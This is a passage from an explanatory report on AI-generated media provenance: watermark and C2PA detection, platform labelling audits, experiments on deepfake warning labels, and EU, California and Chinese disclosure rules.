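The second audit suggests that poor coordination caused many of the failures. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, noted in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video. But Meta's AI tool used an older metadata field and did not appear to attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram recognised some of the tool's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Parsons, the Adobe executive who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials for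 internal purposes without showing them to users.

Advertising may be worse. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reported an October analysis by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, and the count depends on its own judgment of which files are synthetic. It flagged one file in 11, which implies a total of about 37,000 files. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, around half of the 3,379 would be mistakes. Even then, only two of the remaining 1,600 or so would have disclosed AI use.

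### Checking a file yourself

A person who sees no label can try a company's public detector, which laws in California and the European Union now promote or require. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, and found them for six. Only one detector recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

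In a Reuters test the month before, Meta's detection tool recognised all 40 images that reporters had made with the company's Muse Image generator, but missed 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, as GDN Online reported. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. People often crop pictures with no intent to deceive. Sarah Barrington, who led the voice-clone experiment, was more positive about watermarking in general, telling Reuters (2026) that catching even 90% of cases would be "a great leap from 0".

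Until recently, anyone checking a file also had to guess which company's detector to use. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, but its detector recognised only OpenAI's files, and Google's Gemini app recognised only Google's. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. An overview by the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, explains that Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance have their own watermarks and detectors.

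Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which Simons criticised as an obstacle. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also sets daily limits and bans bulk checking. Some restrictions make sense, because attackers can learn to defeat a watermark by submitting many files and studying the results. For this reason, Young and colleagues advise extra safeguards before a company makes its detector public.

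If the portal returns "Watermark detected", that is strong evidence that someone made or edited the file with a participating company's AI, although Google concedes that there are very rare false alarms. "Watermark not detected" means much less, because a synthetic file may come from another generator, predate the watermark, or have lost its mark through heavy editing.

Suppose again that 50 files in every thousand are fake, and that ten of the fakes carry a mark the portal can read. Even if the portal finds all ten and raises no false alarms, 40 of the 990 files with a clean result are still fake. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a file is fake only from 5% to about 4%.

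## Do labels help viewers, and which approach should policy put first?

Even when a mark survives and a platform detects it, viewers still have to see the label, understand it and let it change what they believe. Experiments on that last step suggest that labels reduce a deepfake's influence but don't eliminate it.

### Noticing and understanding

A label's wording affects how viewers interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, reviews earlier work in which people correctly took "AI Generated" to mean that software had made the content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Gamage and colleagues showing that placement and visual form also matter. A platform therefore has to decide whether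 its label describes how a file was made or warns of deception, and a manifest or watermark provides evidence only of how the file was made.

People may also miss the label. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing their warning for at least five seconds before the video began. They note that real-world labels are often subtle and may work less well than theirs did.

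### What happens after the warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people disregard a video after learning it is fake. In the second, 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, others saw a deepfake with a different face, and a control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

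Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read that this video was a deepfake, and some read nothing. The table shows how many judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Saw the deepfake | Saw the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group the figure was 10.4%, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect:

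(86.5 − 47.1) / (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 0.52

Each warning group had only 34 to 40 people, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points or more. But the other two experiments gave similar results. In the third, 223 people in Britain saw a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of people given no warning believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those given a specific warning.

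Disbelief only partly explains why people ignored the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

When participants explained why they thought the video was fake, more of them mentioned the video itself, such as its visual defects, than the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of 30 mentioned the video and only six mentioned the warning. Some viewers may therefore treat a label as a reason to look for flaws, which brings back the weaknesses of perceptual detection. If so, labels could become less persuasive as fakes improve and viewers find no flaws to confirm them.

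The remaining influence may have a more innocent explanation. Carter is fictional, and his confession was almost the only thing participants knew about him, so when asked whether he was guilty, they might reasonably have treated the video as a clue to the story rather than as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

In each of two experiments by Spearing and colleagues, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. Some viewers received a warning that the content was likely to be false, but they were still more inclined to think the politician guilty than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, this information and the warning cut the video's effect on perceived guilt by only about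 half.

The researchers suggest that people dislike a gap in a story, and the briefing named no other suspect. If the researchers are right, a label would work better alongside an account of what really happened. Viewers can sometimes find that account by checking sources, but not from the data in a file.

### Effects on everything else

Warnings can also reduce belief in real recordings. In the Carter experiment, the general warning lowered the average guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning did not make viewers significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, so they seem to have become vaguely distrustful. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

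When the specific warning was falsely applied to the real video, the share of people who relied on the video was 24 points lower than with no warning. This gives a rough idea of how much a reversal attack, or a platform's honest mistake, could reduce reliance on a genuine witness's video. The same false warning lowered belief in the real influencer video by only about four points, which could be due to chance.

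Accurate labels can also have drawbacks. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and the other half saw it unlabelled. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. An "AI-generated" label does not indicate whether an article is true, so a publisher that uses AI carefully and discloses it may lose trust that a less honest competitor keeps.

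It is harder to say whether labelling some fakes makes unlabelled ones more credible. When researchers put warnings on some disputed claims, people found the unmarked ones more believable, even after learning how the labelling worked. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, but the experiments behind it used warnings about accuracy, not AI labels. Other studies cited by Spearing and colleagues found the opposite: warnings about AI reduced trust in both true and false information. Spearing and colleagues showed each of their own participants only one video, so their results cannot settle the question.

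An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that the effect of AI labels depends on context. They showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described some as AI-written. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. Social media feeds are such mixtures, and the audits found that many AI posts carry no label. If more AI posts were labelled, it would be more reasonable to trust an unlabelled post, but this would also help the few forgers who still avoided a label.

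### What governments have required

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it, and anyone covered by the Act who uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

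The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in June 2026 that describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must generally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because the Commission concluded that no single technique meets all the legal requirements. They must also offer detection tools, usually free, and make watermark detection work across companies by February 2027.

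Under Article 50, platforms do not have to label deepfakes that other people made and they merely distribute, according to the law firm Reed Smith, although the Commission encourages them to. Audits have found many failures at this stage. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) tested how platforms handle AI content under EU law, using files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway that all carried C2PA data before upload. These companies had therefore done much of their part, and the rest was up to the platforms.

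California does place duties on platforms. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the original schedule. From 2 August 2026, companies whose image, video or audio generators had more than a million monthly users had to embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users from January 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must support it from 2028. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate one.

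California changed its rules for AI companies after eight weeks, enacting SB 1000 on 30 September with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 extends the law to generators of any size that are publicly accessible in the state. It keeps the hidden disclosures but drops the requirement to offer a visible label. Companies must still provide the free tool, but can now rely on one from a third party. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

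The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, gave the implied truth effect as one reason for the change. His statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). He argued that visible labels suggest that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not that is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported most of the bill but objected to this part, because a visible label is the quickest way for a consumer to learn where content came from.

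The experiments give Becker's worry some support, but they don't show that viewers are better off with no label. His change also makes viewers depend more on platforms, which have a poor record. The platform rules that start in January should show whether that was wise.

China requires both visible and hidden labels, and since September 2025 its rules have covered services that generate synthetic content and services that distribute it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the one in Lancaster. Someone posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, and the authorities detained the publisher even though the post carried an AI label. Although the label was accurate, the post still falsely claimed that a bridge had collapsed. Britain had no comparable labelling requirement when Faegre Drinker reviewed the rules in July 2026.

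Governments have been less demanding about media literacy. EU law has required member states to promote it since 2018. A 2023 California law, AB 873, required the state's curriculum commission to consider adding it when revising guidance for schools. Britain's Online Safety Act, also from 2023, gave the regulator Ofcom a duty to help the public understand misinformation, but Britain does not require synthetic media to be marked. The AI Act's literacy requirement is narrower. According to Reed Smith, companies must train the staff who handle transparency but have no duty to teach the public.

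Part of the difference is that watermarking rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can test whether a file carries a watermark, but regulators can't penalize a school for failing to teach discernment whenever a former pupil believes a fake.

### Provenance first or literacy first?

The case for putting provenance first is that one company's decision can mark every picture its generator makes, while teaching has to reach people one at a time and its effects often fade. Watermarks can also expose careless hoaxers. Wu and colleagues mention a hoax photograph of a hospitalised US senator that Google's watermark detector helped debunk in July 2026.

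But this spares individuals less work than it seems to. Senator Josh Becker says in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that the aim is to give people better information "so they can decide for themselves who and what to trust." People still have to make that decision, and the warning experiments show how imperfectly they use the information. Platforms could take on more of this work by using the marks themselves, for example by refusing undisclosed synthetic ads.

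The case for teaching discernment first begins with forgers who avoid marks and people who repost real footage under a false caption. Labelling rules for AI would do nothing about an old war video passed off as new, while viewers who habitually trace claims to their source could expose both kinds of deception.

But most people won't investigate most posts. Source checking is more dependable when an institution makes it a rule, as Network Rail did. Wu and colleagues describe a fraud against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that combined cloned executives' voices with fake message threads. They advise finance staff to confirm new payment instructions by calling a number they have verified independently.

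A government can also pursue both approaches, because AI companies and platforms pay for most of the marking, while schools and regulators pay for the teaching. Choosing what to enforce is harder. Marks depend on platforms to display them, so requiring platforms to do so would probably help viewers more than adding another requirement for AI generators.

### Marking what is real

Instagram's Adam Mosseri argued in a post at the end of 2025 that it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media. He expects platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as it improves, and he suggested that camera makers sign images at capture. Incentives also favour signing real images, since photographers who want to be believed have a reason to keep the signature, but forgers will want to remove any mark that identifies a fake.

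Mosseri's employer has an interest in this proposal because it would move much of the work from platforms to camera makers, and Instagram had the worst labelling record in Indicator's March 2026 audit. That doesn't make him wrong, but signed photographs would depend on platforms too.

WITNESS has warned since 2019 that systems for proving authenticity could harm people who can't use them, such as someone filming police violence on an old phone. If audiences come to expect signatures, officials can dismiss the footage because it lacks one. The best reply is that a signature should make a recording more credible, but a missing one shouldn't make it less credible. C2PA's supporters can teach that rule, but the Airbnb experiment suggests that people judge an item partly by what surrounds it, so unsigned footage may seem less credible beside signed footage.

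A signature can also put the person filming at risk, because metadata may record the time, place and device. Software can leave out these details, and California generally forbids its verification tools from revealing personal information without consent. But omitting details to protect the person filming often makes the footage less convincing.

AI labels raise another privacy problem. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that people with conditions such as ALS, a disease that can take away speech, use AI voices to talk. A label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. After that, the hidden disclosure must state whether a system is assistive. This distinguishes the voice from an ordinary deepfake, but anyone who checks the file may learn that the speaker is disabled.

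### Liability first

Farid would pursue the companies that host harmful fakes and profit from them. His argument is strongest for sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate a person even when every viewer knows they are fake. Wu and colleagues recount that in June 2026 Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using people's personal information to generate such images with Grok. Press estimates put the number of these images at about 1.8 million since late December 2025, though the Commissioner did not settle on a figure. The Grok files tested in *Drowning in AI Slop* carried C2PA data, but even a perfect label would not have helped the people shown in the sexual deepfakes.

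The United States has moved in this direction too. Its Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing it in May 2026.

Liability is slow, and Farid himself thinks the contest over a viral post ends within 20 minutes. The person who made a fake may be anonymous or abroad, and a company that fears lawsuits may remove satire or genuine evidence. Farid's focus on companies partly addresses anonymity, because a service that sells sexual deepfakes needs hosting and payment processing, and the firms that provide these are easier to find than the service's users. Excessive removal is less of a risk with sexual images published without consent than with political videos, where a platform would have to judge what is true.

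Provenance can make liability easier to enforce. California requires hidden disclosures to include a unique identifier, which investigators might use to find the account that made an abusive image if the AI company keeps suitable records. But a government could also use those records to find someone who made a satirical video of its leader.
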